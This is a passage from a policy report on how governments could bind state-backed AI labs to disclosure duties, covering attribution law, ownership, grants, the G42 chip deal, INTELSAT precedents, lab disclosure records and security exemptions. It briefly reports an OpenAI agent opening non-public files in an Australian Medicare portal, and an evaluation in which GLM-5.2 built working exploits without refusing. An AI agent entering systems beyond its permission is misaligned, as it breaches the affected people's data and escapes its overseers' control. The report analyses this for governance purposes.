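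In these five cases, compliance was better where it was checked, at least according to public records. The worst disputes were over China's missile exports, for which the regime had no inspectors. But five chosen cases cannot show that checking caused the better compliance. Incentives also differed, since measurement laboratories want their results to agree and chemical laboratories earn money when foreign regulators trust them, while a missile exporter may earn money by breaking the promise. The states that accepted inspections may also have already intended to comply. And the records are not equally visible, since an intelligence agency may publicise an alleged missile sale while a chemical inspector's report stays confidential.

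The timing of the benefits also differed. India had to pass an evaluation before other countries were obliged to accept its data. China received relief from sanctions in 1992, 1994 and 2000 largely because it made new promises, before anyone could know whether its companies would keep them. An AI body could follow the chemical model by giving an observer-partner the low-risk papers and training at once, and the more valuable benefits only after outsiders had checked how that state supervises its labs.

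## How a government binds a lab it backs

A government's international promise binds the government, but a lab it backs is usually a separate legal person with its own managers and contracts. The lab has no duty to an AI body until its government turns the promise into a domestic obligation. In some countries a ratified treaty becomes domestic law automatically, but a promise to an informal body such as the Network would not be part of a treaty, and even a treaty may impose duties only on governments.

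The government's options depend on how it backs the lab. An owner has votes, a funder can stop paying, and a government with authority over the lab can give it orders. These powers don't always go together. A ministry may pay for a university institute whose research it cannot direct, while a senior official may control a company in which the state holds few shares.

### When the state is responsible for the lab's conduct

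If a lab stays silent, the members will want to know whether the state has broken its promise. The International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts, set out the general rules in its *Draft Articles on Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts* (2001). A state commits a wrongful act when conduct that the law attributes to it breaches one of its international obligations. Three of the articles matter most for labs:

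- **Article 4** covers state organs, such as ministries and armed forces. The state is responsible for their conduct even when they exceed their powers, according to Chambers' *General Rules of Attribution Under ILC Articles*. A military lab would normally come under this article. A government cannot avoid responsibility just by denying that a body is an organ, as the law firm Vasil Kisil & Partners' *Attribution of acts or omissions to the state* explains.
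- **Article 5** covers separate bodies that exercise governmental authority under the law, but only while they are exercising it. The usual example is a railway company with police powers. The state is responsible for its policing, but not for its ticket sales. If the law let an AI institute approve other companies' models, the article would cover those approvals but probably not the institute's own training runs.
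- **Article 8** covers anyone acting on the state's instructions or under its direction or control. The control has to extend to the conduct in question. An order to hide a test result would count, while general influence over a lab's strategy usually would not.

Even full state ownership of a company does not by itself meet any of these tests. Sweden said in 2017 that it wholly or partly owned about 48 companies with some 137,000 employees (Baetens, 2021), and it would be odd to treat each of their business decisions as an act of the Swedish state.

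A minority shareholding is weaker still, though the term "state-owned" can hide this. UNCTAD, the UN's trade and development body, counts a company as state-owned if the government has a controlling interest, which can be a "significant minority" (Bekker 2023, *State responsibility for acts of SOEs*). A lab in which the government holds a 40% stake could therefore count as state-owned under UNCTAD's definition without the state being responsible for what the lab publishes.

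These rules give governments a reason to keep their distance, since closer direction makes them responsible for more of a lab's conduct. An AI body can reduce the problem by having the state promise a result, namely that the named labs will disclose. The state would then break its promise if a lab stayed silent, whether or not the law attributed the silence to the state. If the text only says that the state will "ensure" disclosure, lawyers may argue over whether a serious effort is enough.

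This assumes that the promise is legally binding. If it is a political declaration, breaking it is not a wrongful act in law, though the members can still complain or withdraw the state's seat. Even if the state is found responsible, the government still needs power over the lab to obtain the missing document.

### Shares and board seats

A sole owner can usually replace the directors and write a disclosure duty into the company's constitution. This may take only weeks if the government controls the shares directly, or longer if a state fund with independent managers holds them.

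A minority owner can ask questions, propose a resolution and perhaps appoint some directors, but it has to persuade the other shareholders, who can outvote it. In Britain, for example, changing a company's constitution takes 75% of the votes cast, so a shareholder with 40% can block a change but cannot make one alone. Any directors it appoints may not be able to help much, because directors generally owe their duties to the company and cannot simply pass its secrets to a shareholder.

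Special rights can give a government more power than a small stake normally would. When Nippon Steel bought US Steel, the US government required a "golden share", which carries special powers regardless of how much of the company it represents. A government could seek a similar right over disclosure, ideally when it first invests and the lab needs its money, because the other owners have less reason to agree later. A lab can still escape ownership control by moving the work to an affiliate that the state does not own, or by issuing new shares until the state's stake gives it little influence.

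### Grants and computing power

A ministry can make a grant conditional on test reports, access for inspectors and permission to give the AI body the same reports and access. If the lab refuses, the ministry can withhold the next payment. These conditions can apply to a new lab from the first payment. The ministry may have to wait until an existing lab's grant comes up for renewal, because it usually cannot add a major condition partway through without the lab's consent. A lab with other income can do its most sensitive work outside the grant, but this is harder for a lab that depends entirely on the state.

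Withholding computing power can work faster. A government that runs a computing centre can make disclosure a condition of using it and suspend a lab's account within days. The lab may then rent computers elsewhere, and losing access will not much affect a model it has already finished training.

#### The American chips for G42

The United Arab Emirates and its AI company G42 show how such conditions can reach a company through a foreign government. G42 is state-backed in the sense that the national security adviser, Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed al Nahyan, controls it, according to Hindustan Times' *U.A.E. Rewarded With Coveted AI Chips for Supporting U.S. War in Iran*. Its shareholders also include Microsoft and the American investment firm Silver Lake. G42 wanted Nvidia's most advanced chips, and export controls gave the US government a say in whether it got them.

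In November 2025 the US Commerce Department allowed G42 and the Saudi company Humain to each buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300 chips. Both companies had to meet "rigorous security and reporting requirements", according to the department's *Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports*. The department's export control office, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), was to monitor compliance (Pietsch, 2025, *Nvidia Chip Sales to G42, Humain Approved by Commerce Department*).

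Outsiders know little about the detailed terms. According to a Bloomberg article carried by The Edge Singapore, people familiar with the wider agreements between the governments said these included measures to keep the technology from foreign adversaries, but would not describe the security conditions. The Middle East Institute's *US Authorizes Chips for the UAE Saudi Arabia* (2026) urged the Commerce Department to publish the requirements.

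G42 called the arrangement the Regulated Technology Environment and described it in a press release as a compliance framework approved under Commerce Department guidelines. In July 2026, Talal Al Kaissi, who runs G42's cloud division, Core42, said the framework has physical protections against diversion of the chips and further controls on access to the systems. He said it grew out of a government-to-government assurance agreement the UAE had signed, according to The National's *US decision to raise UAE export status will strengthen AI security* (2026). An observer-partner would need much the same sequence, in which the state gives an assurance and the company builds a system to carry it out.

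The first chips had arrived by May 2026. On 10 July the Commerce Department changed the terms again in a Federal Register rule, *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026). The rule allowed UAE government agencies, G42, Core42 and eight American companies to receive any number of advanced AI chips without a licence, though restrictions on dangerous uses and users still applied. The department cited both the UAE's export controls and its help in the war with Iran, so the easier terms were not simply a reward for G42's compliance.

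The Commerce Department's approval for UAE government agencies does not cover state-owned corporations or the agencies' contractors and grantees. The department approved G42 and Core42 by name. Other companies can apply, and the Secretary of Commerce has 30 days to decide. An AI safety body could likewise list the labs that a state's promise covers, instead of letting the state decide later.

Access for G42 and Core42 expires on 6 April 2027 unless BIS gives notice otherwise. In the rule's introduction, the department says the two companies will have to reapply if they have not "become U.S. companies" by then, but it does not define the phrase. EnterpriseAM's *Will G42 become a US company?* (2026) reported in November that export control experts did not know whether incorporating in an American state would be enough, or whether American investors would need a majority stake. Bloomberg had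 reported in September that G42 had held exploratory talks about selling a majority stake.

The expiry date gives the United States a strong bargaining position, but the UAE has one too. Microsoft and Silver Lake want G42 to keep its access, and the UAE invests in American AI companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI. Chips already delivered will keep working if the United States stops new sales, so the threat to stop them weakens as G42 acquires more chips.

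The case is good evidence that a company will accept demanding conditions to get computing power, but weaker evidence that it will accept transparency requirements. The known conditions concern the security of the chips, and G42 reports to the US government. No published condition requires it to disclose what its models can do, and its published safety framework is separate from these conditions. The July rule also omits the reporting requirements of November 2025. Al Kaissi said the security measures would remain, but outsiders cannot check this against published terms.

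A sale would also change who can commit G42. An American owner might not follow the UAE government's instructions, and American law enforcement with a warrant could obtain the company's data even if it were stored abroad. If the UAE had promised an AI body that G42 would disclose its test results, the government might no longer be able to keep that promise. Any agreement would need to cover a change of ownership, perhaps by requiring the buyer to accept the duty to disclose before the sale goes through.

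### Laws, licences and purchase contracts

A law can cover every lab in the country, including those the government neither owns nor funds. The law can require disclosure, give inspectors access and punish refusal. A licence can make disclosure a condition of releasing a model, so the regulator can act before the public can use the model.

Passing a new law is usually slow. China's missile export regulations came almost 11 years after its first promise. Issuing a rule under an existing law can be much quicker. The American chip rule took effect on the day of its release, without public consultation, because the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 already gave the department the power to issue it. So a government may want to have such a law in place before it makes the promise.

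Labs can challenge a rule in court or move their work abroad. If the rule applies only above a certain amount of computing power, they can also design a model to stay just below the threshold. Military labs may be exempt.

A purchase contract applies only to labs that sell to the government. The government can require test reports and access to the model, and can refuse to pay or cancel the contract if the lab does not provide them. It can include these terms in a new contract, but adding them to an existing one may require the lab's agreement.

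A contract's disclosure duty normally covers the product the government is buying, so a lab could disclose tests of a version made for a ministry while saying nothing about its more capable models. The lab could also decline the contract. The reports go to the buyer, which may have agreed to keep them confidential. An AI safety body can use them only if the contract lets the government share them.

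### Naming the lab as the responsible party

The satellite organisation INTELSAT used two linked agreements to bring governments and telecommunications operators into one system. States were parties to its founding treaty, which came into force in 1973 and is printed in the United Nations Treaty Series as *Agreement relating to the International Telecommunications Satellite Organization "INTELSAT"* (1981). Each state also had to sign a second, operating agreement or designate a public or private operator to sign it. The United States designated Comsat, a private company that Congress had created.

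The operators contributed capital and paid to use the satellites. They also had votes on INTELSAT's board, based largely on how much they used the system, with a limit of 40% for any one board member. An observer-partner's lab would have no such vote. But because the operators had signed the second agreement themselves, INTELSAT could deal directly with one that broke it:

1. The board passed a resolution noting the breach, and INTELSAT notified the operator in writing.
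2. The operator had three months to put things right.
3. If it did not, the board could suspend its rights, though not its obligations, and recommend its removal to a meeting of all the signatories.
4. If the operator left, its government had to take its place, designate another operator or leave INTELSAT.

The last step kept the government involved. An operator could also withdraw voluntarily on three months' notice, but its government then faced the same three choices. (Failure to pay had its own, more automatic procedure.)

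The treaty also required disclosure. If a company in a member state planned a separate satellite system for international public communications, the state or its designated operator had to give INTELSAT all relevant information first. INTELSAT then had six months to make recommendations. The duty could therefore cover a company that had signed neither agreement. It did not cover satellite facilities built solely for national security.

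The *Convention on the International Maritime Satellite Organization (INMARSAT)* set up a similar organisation for communications with ships. Article 4 required a state to give its designated operator appropriate guidance and instructions, within the limits of domestic law. The state was not liable for the operator's obligations under the operating agreement, but it had to ensure that the operator did not violate the state's own treaty obligations. An AI agreement could similarly make the lab liable for filing its report and the government responsible for ensuring that domestic law allowed the lab to do so.

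INTELSAT is an imperfect comparison for AI because a government could replace one telephone operator with another, but a second lab cannot disclose the first lab's secret test results. INTELSAT's operators also wanted the satellite service, whereas an AI lab may gain little from being the designated party. It would probably agree only if the government offered money or computing power, or required its participation by law. If the lab later withdrew, the government would need one of these means to obtain the missing information.

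INTELSAT also illustrates the risk of a change in ownership. In 2001 its member states transferred the satellite business to a private company and kept a small intergovernmental organisation, ITSO, to protect public service. They regarded certain radio frequencies, tied to particular satellite positions, as their common heritage. Some of these positions were lost after privatisation, according to ITSO's *Report of the DG on the Amended Article XII(c)(ii)* (2026). In one case, the responsible national authority asked to cancel the registration four days before a treaty amendment protecting it took effect.

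That amendment came into force in January 2017. If the private company gives up the frequencies, misuses them or goes bankrupt, governments may now authorise only successors that have signed a public services agreement, according to ITSO (2025). An AI body could include such a rule from the start, so that a lab's disclosure duty passes to any company that takes over its models.

### China's AI Safety and Development Association

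China has an organisation that looks like a natural choice for the designated party. The China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA) started in February 2025, alongside the Paris AI summit. It describes its role as "representing China in dialogue and collaboration" with similar institutions abroad, according to DigiChina's *What do we know about China's new AI safety institute?*

But no published source shows that the association has authority over labs. *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) found that the association did not test models itself or impose binding requirements on developers. It brought together existing institutions, including Tsinghua University, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence and the Shanghai AI Lab. Each kept its independent identity, and several tested models. The association's leaders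 said the government supported it, which Singer and colleagues found credible, though the exact relationship was unclear. Geopolitechs' *Notes from the Paris AI Action Summit* described the association as a loose network without a secretariat or executive body.

The Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* (2026) suggests that China still lacks a body with clear authority to evaluate the risks of frontier AI, although several ministries, the security services, the military and CnAISDA all have a stake in AI safety.

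CnAISDA could attend meetings and explain Chinese research, and its members could volunteer their own test results. But it could not make an unwilling lab disclose anything unless the government gave it that power or a ministry enforced its requests.

### An invented example with three labs

Suppose a state becomes an observer-partner in a body that expects labs to publish tests of dangerous capabilities before they release a model or hand it over. The state owns 40% of lab A through an investment fund, fully funds institute B and runs military lab C. Later, C adapts a model that B built.

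| Route | Lab A | Institute B | Military lab C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shares and board seats | The fund can press for disclosure, but others can outvote it | None | None; the defence ministry can give orders |
| Grants and computing power | Only if A needs state support | Strong, especially when funding comes up for renewal | The ministry controls the budget |
| Law or licence | Applies if it covers private labs | Applies if it covers research institutes | Often exempt |
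| Purchase contract | Covers only what A sells to the state | Adds little to the funding agreement | Not needed inside the ministry |
| Designation | Needs A's consent or a law | Can be a condition of funding | Possible by order |
| State responsible for the lab's conduct? | Only if it directs or controls the conduct, or gives A public powers | The same; paying the costs is not enough | Yes, as a state organ |

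Suppose a government fund owns 40% of lab A and appoints two of its five board members. Those two vote to publish A's tests, but the other three vote against because they fear losing trade secrets. The government's shares don't let it overrule them, so it must pass a law or offer something A wants, such as access to a state computing centre. The government may not have promised anything about A, because a 40% stake may not make the lab state-backed unless the agreement lists it by name.

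B is easier. The funding agreement requires B to publish its tests, and B does so before giving the model to C. C then trains the model further on material about attacking computer networks, which makes it much better at cyberattacks, but C publishes nothing because the agreement exempts military work.

Here the disclosure duty is lost, even though the state has the most direct control over C. B's report is accurate for the model B tested, and the state can honestly tell the AI body that B complied, but the body doesn't know that a more dangerous version exists. C may also discover a serious weakness in B's original model that B missed. Unless C tells B, other users of the original will not learn about it.

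The state could close part of this gap by requiring B to record every transfer of its model and to notify the body when a copy goes to a lab outside the standard. It could also order C to tell B about weaknesses in the original model, without revealing how the military version works. The state might refuse the first measure, because even a notice that C has received the model would reveal something about its military programme.

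## What labs are asked to disclose, and what state-backed labs have disclosed

A government with enough power over a lab still has to decide what to make it disclose. Existing pledges and rules cover four main kinds of disclosure, from least to most demanding: a published safety framework, a report on a particular model, notice of serious incidents, and access for outside evaluators.

### Four kinds of disclosure

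Labs publish their safety frameworks and update them from time to time, and readers can check them against the Seoul pledges, whose text is in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). Under the pledges, a lab should set thresholds beyond which a risk would be intolerable, explain how it chose them, give examples, and describe what it will do if a model reaches one. Missing thresholds are easier to spot than vague ones. If a lab promises not to release a model with "unacceptable" risks but never defines the word, outsiders can't tell when it has broken the promise.

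A model report covers one system. In it, the lab explains which dangerous abilities it tested for, how it ran the tests, what it found and which safeguards it added. Labs usually publish the report when they release the model, though a regulator may get a fuller version. Readers can compare the report with the lab's own framework. If the framework lists cyberattacks as a severe risk, the report should include cyber results. Test conditions also matter, because a model tested with its safeguards on may refuse tasks it could do and so look less capable than it is.

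A lab reports a serious incident to an authority, usually within days of learning about it, and may never tell the public. The report should cover what happened, who was affected, what part the model played and what the lab has done since. It is very hard for outsiders to tell whether a lab that reports nothing has had no incidents or has kept them quiet. Usually someone else, such as an employee or the owner of the affected computer, has to expose an unreported incident.

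Giving evaluators access is the most far-reaching form of disclosure because the lab does not control the results. Outsiders run their own tests on the model, preferably before release, and may need the lab to turn off the safeguards or explain how the model works. Their report should state which version they tested, how long they had access and what restrictions applied. Otherwise a reader can't tell a thorough examination from a short demonstration.

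### What the main instruments require

| Instrument | Safety framework | Model report | Incident notice | Evaluator access |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seoul commitments (2024) | Public, by February 2025 | Public account of capabilities and limits, in no fixed format | Only a promise to work towards sharing information | Outside testing, on terms the lab sets |
| OECD reporting framework (2025) | Public answers about the lab's general practice | No separate report for each model | Answers about how the lab manages incidents, but no notices | None |
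| EU code of practice (2025) | For the regulator | For the regulator, with a specification of intended behaviour | To the authorities, within 2 to 15 days | Tests must be valid and reproducible |
| Chinese industry commitments (2024) | Openness in general terms | Openness in general terms | Only under separate laws on unlawful content | No known duty |
| The Network's guidance (2026) | None | None | None | Advice on running and recording tests, but no right of access |

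Under the Seoul commitments, a signatory may keep information from the public if disclosure would increase risk, or would reveal sensitive commercial information out of proportion to the benefit for society. It should still share the details with "trusted actors", including the government of the country where it is headquartered. This is a particular weakness for state-backed labs, because a lab owned by its government could meet the duty by telling its owner, while a private company would have to tell an outsider. An agreement with an observer-partner would therefore have to name a recipient outside the home state.

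The OECD's reporting framework is a voluntary questionnaire, launched in February 2025 for the G7's Hiroshima Process on advanced AI. It covers seven areas, including risk assessment, security and incident management, according to the *AI Safety Index* (2026), in which the Future of Life Institute, an American nonprofit, grades AI companies on safety. The OECD publishes each submission in full. Every lab answers the same questions, so readers can see when one has skipped a topic. But the answers describe a lab's general practice, so a lab can explain how it would handle an incident without reporting any.

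The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI is much more specific. It isn't legally binding, but a company can follow it to show it is meeting its duties under the EU's AI Act, which took effect for these models in August 2025. A signatory's model report must specify the principles the model should follow, how it should rank them, which topics it should refuse, and its system prompt (the developer's standing instructions). After a serious incident, the company must report the timeline, the harm, the affected parties and the root cause to the authorities. It then sends an update every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident.

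The Future of Life Institute recorded Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Mistral as signatories of the code. xAI had signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta had declined to sign. The three Chinese companies in the index, Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek and Zhipu, had taken no public position. The AI Act itself applies to anyone who puts a model on the EU market, so it covers a state-backed lab that sells there, even if the lab's government has joined no international body, but not a lab that works only for its own government.

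In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies signed their own AI Safety Commitments. *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a list kept by METR, an American nonprofit that tests AI models, links to a Carnegie Endowment article on how these commitments mirror the Seoul ones. Chinese rules from 2023 also require companies that offer generative AI to the public to remove unlawful content, retrain or adjust their models where necessary, and report the incident to the authorities. The Future of Life Institute notes that this reporting duty has no direct connection to catastrophic risks. Chinese labs therefore have a channel for reporting to their own government, but it mostly concerns what chatbots tell people.

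*Best Practice*, from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, is guidance for evaluators who use existing sets of questions. It covers only automated tests, in which software grades a model's answers. It leaves out attempts to break through safeguards, tests of AI agents, and studies of how much a model helps people carry out a task. An evaluator looking for severe risks would need most of these.

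Even so, the guidance can help readers judge whether an evaluation report is complete. Evaluators should record the exact version of the model, the company that ran it for them, whether the safeguards were on, and the settings they tried and discarded. They should also reserve some questions, typically 20 to 30%, for the final test and not look at them while adjusting their prompts. If a report does not mention this split, the evaluators may have tuned the model on the same questions they scored it on, and the score may be too high.

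A state without a seat can follow all of this guidance, because it is public, but it includes no rule on how much to reveal. The members had not agreed on what evaluators should share and what they should withhold, according to UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*, which summarises their December 2025 meeting in San Diego.

Six American companies also have deadlines under the voluntary White House accord they signed in September 2026. Officials met SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic on 3 December to set the dates, CNA reported. By 31 December, the companies are to form an internal team, hire an external auditor to monitor model safety and announce a process for internal controls. By 31 January 2027, they are to have minimum internal standards in place and will aim to have an independent board committee review their compliance.

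An external auditor lets someone outside the company examine its models, but the announced dates don't commit the company to publishing the findings. The dates are still a useful comparison for an AI body, because a state-backed lab with no auditor by early 2027 would have promised less than its main American competitors. It is too soon to know whether those competitors will keep their promises.

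### The record of five labs

#### G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute

G42, the Abu Dhabi company that the UAE's national security adviser controls, was one of the 16 companies that made the Seoul commitments in May 2024. In 2025 it published its Frontier AI Safety Framework, the main document it had promised. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites the framework. The independent counts don't cover G42's reports on particular models, its handling of incidents or the access it gives evaluators.

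The Technology Innovation Institute (TII), which develops the Falcon models, belongs to the Abu Dhabi government. It made the same commitments on the same day, and the UK government's announcement singled out TII and Zhipu as signs of the agreement's wide reach. But in December 2025, ten months after the deadline, METR still listed TII among the signatories that had not published a framework. TII may have published one since, as no later count includes it.

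The UAE thus had one lab that had published a framework and one that had not. The lab without one was TII, the government's own institute, where the state should find it easiest to give an order. The labs made the commitments themselves and no government had promised anything on their behalf, so the missing framework doesn't show that the government tried and failed to get one. If the UAE had made such a promise as an observer-partner, it too would have been responsible for TII's missing framework.

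TII has released the weights (trained parameters) of many Falcon models, so anyone can download, run and test them without asking TII. But outsiders can do this only once a model is public, when it is too late to stop a dangerous release.

#### The Shanghai AI Laboratory and the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence

These two government-backed research institutes did not make the Seoul commitments, so neither had a framework due by the Paris summit. The Shanghai lab published one anyway in July 2025, with Concordia AI, a Beijing consultancy. This framework for managing frontier risks sets "red lines" for intolerable dangers and "yellow lines" as early warnings. A companion report covers tests of several developers' models for risks such as help with cyberattacks and biological weapons. Together these documents are closer to the Seoul model than anything Zhipu has published. But the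 framework is addressed to AI developers in general, so it is unclear what the lab has committed to do with its own models.

The Beijing Academy runs FlagEval, a platform for evaluating AI models. This shows technical skill and could make the academy a useful partner in joint testing. But such a platform mostly produces information about other developers' models, while a transparency standard would call for disclosures about the academy's own.

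Neither institute appears in METR's list, which covers the Seoul signatories, or among the nine companies that the Future of Life Institute grades. If China became an observer-partner, the members would start without an independent record of either institute's compliance.

#### Zhipu

Zhipu, now called Z.ai, grew out of Tsinghua University in 2019. It has received substantial state money, but that doesn't necessarily make it a state-backed lab. In July 2025 it secured 1 billion yuan ($140 million) from Shanghai's state-backed investors, according to Caixin's *China’s Zhipu AI Secures $140 Million Investment From Shanghai State Funds* (2025). An AI-generated digest attached to the article lists some earlier investments: more than 1 billion yuan in March 2025 from investors including two state-owned groups in Hangzhou, 200 million yuan in April from Beijing's AI industry fund, and money from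 state investors from Zhuhai and Chengdu.

These rounds come to at least 2.2 billion yuan, or roughly a fifth of the more than 10 billion that Caixin says Zhipu had raised by then. Some of the rest may also have come from state funds. Zhipu then sold shares to the public in Hong Kong in January 2026. These figures don't show that any government owns Zhipu, provided most of its money or can direct it. The known state shareholders belong to several cities, which may want different things. An agreement with China would have to name Zhipu to be sure of covering it.

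Zhipu made the Seoul commitments in May 2024 but had not published a safety framework by June 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute. It also had not answered the OECD questionnaire, though the institute noted that Zhipu is not based in a G7 country. Zhipu did answer the institute's own survey, unlike Alibaba Cloud and DeepSeek, and the institute found it more transparent than its Chinese peers.

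Zhipu (Z.ai) was selective in its reporting on GLM-5.2, an open-weight model it released on 16 June 2026. *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), by the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), compared Zhipu's published results with CAISI's own tests. Zhipu had published coding results, and CAISI reproduced its scores on two science and mathematics tests. But Zhipu had reported no results on the model's cyber capabilities, its resistance to hijacking by attackers, or its safeguards.

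CAISI judged GLM-5.2 to be about as capable at cyber tasks as Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic had released four months earlier. The model refused most openly malicious requests about cyberattacks, but it refused none of the ten tasks in which CAISI had it build working exploits for known software flaws. It also answered sensitive biology questions more often than the American models did.

SaferAI, a nonprofit that assesses AI risk, reported an even worse result, with no refusals on its cyber and biology tasks, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. The difference probably comes from how the evaluators worded their requests, since CAISI also got no refusals when it set technical tasks without an openly malicious purpose. CAISI works for a government that regards China as a rival, so it matters that a separate organisation found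 the same weakness.

Neither test needed Zhipu's cooperation. CAISI downloaded the weights and ran the model on its own servers. As with TII's Falcon models, outsiders could test the model only after its release, and anyone who downloads the weights can also remove the safeguards.

Zhipu was more careful with its next model, GLM-5.3. It disclosed that the model had become better at finding and exploiting software flaws, and delayed releasing the weights to allow safety testing, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. Digitimes (2026) reported that Anthropic warned in October 2026 that the model still lacked sufficient protections. Anthropic competes with Zhipu, so its warning carries less weight than a test by an independent body. Still, Zhipu told the public about a dangerous ability before releasing the weights, which is the purpose of a model report. It had not, however, published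 the framework that should have set out when such a delay was necessary.

### Do state-backed labs disclose less?

METR's count, the simplest measure, records whether each of the 20 Seoul signatories has published a safety framework, without endorsing the contents. In December 2025, twelve had published one and six had not: 01.AI, Inflection AI, MiniMax, Mistral, TII and Zhipu. IBM had only summarised its existing practices, and Samsung had published a framework for AI that runs on its devices. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) reports that eight signatories had failed to keep the commitment, which matches METR's figures if IBM and Samsung count as failures.

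Of the two signatories that a state clearly owns or controls, G42 published and TII did not. Eleven of the other 18 published. If Zhipu is also counted as state-backed, one of the three state-backed labs published, as did 11 of the other 17.

Three labs are too few to show whether state backing makes a lab more secretive, even though the gap looks large. If the 12 publishers had been chosen at random, a given group of three signatories would have included at most one publisher about 34% of the time. A single new document from TII would make the two groups' publication rates almost equal.

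Nationality seems to fit the pattern slightly better. None of the three Chinese signatories had published a framework, and two of them, MiniMax and 01.AI, are not usually thought of as state labs. Those two had very little time before the deadline, which was the Paris summit. They joined the week before, on 7 February 2025, along with two American companies, Nvidia and Magic, according to the regulatory news service MLex (2025). But both American companies had published by December, and the Chinese companies had not. Zhipu, the third Chinese signatory, had nine months before the summit and didn't publish either.

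The Future of Life Institute's index covers more than frameworks. Seven reviewers graded nine companies in six areas, using 37 indicators and evidence gathered up to 3 June 2026, and the institute averaged their grades. On information sharing, Anthropic got a B+, OpenAI and Google DeepMind a B−, and Meta a D+. Zhipu, Alibaba Cloud and xAI got a D, and DeepSeek and Mistral a D−. Zhipu therefore scored well below the best American companies and about average among the rest. The index doesn't include any lab that a government clearly owns or controls, so it can't show how such labs compare with others.

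Published frameworks aren't always informative either. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, assessed twelve of them against practices from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. All scored low, and the commitments were often too vague for a reader to tell whether a company had kept them. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that nuclear power is a demanding comparison because managing AI risk is so new. But the results still make a tick in METR's list weaker evidence of transparency than it looks, both for G42 and for the private companies.

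Labs can also rewrite their frameworks. According to the Future of Life Institute, by mid-2026 Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped earlier pledges to pause if their models came close to certain dangers. The Seoul commitments allow a lab to change its approach if it explains the change publicly. An observer-partner's lab could fairly ask for the same freedom, so an AI body has reason to set minimum contents for a framework and not just require that one exists.

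### The Australian incident

On 18 June 2026, an OpenAI agent opened non-public files in a portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI learned of it in August, and the Australian government was told on 10 September, 84 days after the event. Australia is a full member of the Network, but membership does not give it a right to be told about incidents.

The Future of Life Institute recorded, based on OpenAI's answer to its survey, that the company had no written requirement of its own to notify any outside body. The institute's evidence ends two weeks before the agent opened the files.

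Existing laws would not obviously have helped. California requires a company to report a "critical safety incident" to the state within 15 days of discovering it. New York's law, which takes effect in January 2027, allows 72 hours. Both laws cover only death or injury resulting from theft of a model's weights or loss of control, harm from a catastrophic risk, and a model deceiving its developer in a way that makes catastrophe materially more likely. An agent that reads files it should not have seen may fit none of these categories. Even if it did, the report would go to an American state government, not the Australian government.

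Suppose instead that OpenAI had been under a duty to tell any government whose systems its agents had entered without permission. The effect depends on when in August it found out:

| Rule | If OpenAI learned on 1 August | If OpenAI learned on 31 August |
|---|---|---|
| What happened | 40 days from discovery to notice | 10 days from discovery to notice |
| Notice within 72 hours | Australia hears by 4 August, 37 days earlier | Australia hears by 3 September, 7 days earlier |
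| Notice within 15 days | Australia hears by 16 August, 25 days earlier | Due on 15 September, so no improvement |

A 72-hour rule would have given the government between one and five more weeks to check its logs, close the weakness and warn anyone whose data was in the files. A 15-day rule might have changed nothing. Neither rule could have shortened the 44 to 74 days before OpenAI knew, which was more than half of the delay in either case. To shorten that period, a rule would also have to require labs to record what their agents do on other people's systems and review those records promptly.

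A rule requiring notice to affected states would need a threshold low enough to cover incidents like the one in Australia, which a rule limited to deaths or catastrophes would miss. But ministries would soon ignore the notices if they covered every web page an agent opened by mistake. Entry into a non-public government system is a workable threshold, because the affected government can decide for itself how serious the entry was.

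Who receives the report matters more when the lab is state-backed, because a lab's own government may have reasons to keep quiet if it is the only recipient, especially if the agent found something useful. The lab should therefore notify the affected state directly and copy the AI body. The home government could promise in advance not to block the notice, subject to any national security exemption the members accept.

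A state doesn't need a vote to receive such a notice. Notices are therefore among the more attractive things the members could offer an observer-partner, because American agents could enter its ministries' systems as one entered Australia's. The observer-partner would be asking its own labs to give the same warning it would want from other labs.

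## Exemptions for national security

A government that promises disclosure on behalf of its labs will almost certainly want to exclude some military and intelligence work. It can do this with a national security exemption, a clause that releases activities from a duty when the state says its security is at stake. The members of an AI body could hardly refuse an observer-partner such a clause, since many of them rely on similar ones. But a broadly worded clause could cover every model that worries the members, allowing the state to keep its promise without telling them anything they needed to know.

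### Four questions about an exemption

Two exemptions can use similar words and have very different effects. Four questions help to compare them:

1. Does the exemption cover a purpose, a place, an organisation or a piece of information?
2. Who decides whether it applies?
3. Can anyone review that decision?
4. What must the state or the lab still disclose?

An exemption can cover a purpose, a place, an organisation or information, and this choice determines what a lab can keep back. If the exemption covers a purpose, a lab must report on its chatbot but not on a version it builds to select military targets. If it covers a place, all work in a certain building stays secret, even harmless work. An exemption for an organisation, such as an army research institute, applies wherever its staff work. If the exemption covers information, the lab still files its report but leaves out certain passages.

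Each of these exemptions gives a government a different way to avoid the transparency duty. It can relabel a project as defence work, move it into an exempt building, transfer the team to an army institute, or have an official classify the test results.

If the state alone decides what is exempt and nobody can review its decision, carefully defining the exemption's coverage gives little protection. The fourth question then matters most, because a state that makes the final decision on secrecy can still have a duty to tell the members when it uses the exemption, so that they at least know information is being withheld.

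### The EU AI Act

Article 2(3) of the AI Act, which the law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces in *Article 2*, exempts AI systems insofar as they are sold or used "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes". The exemption applies to any type of organisation, so a private contractor is exempt on the same terms as an army. The article also leaves member states' powers over national security unchanged.

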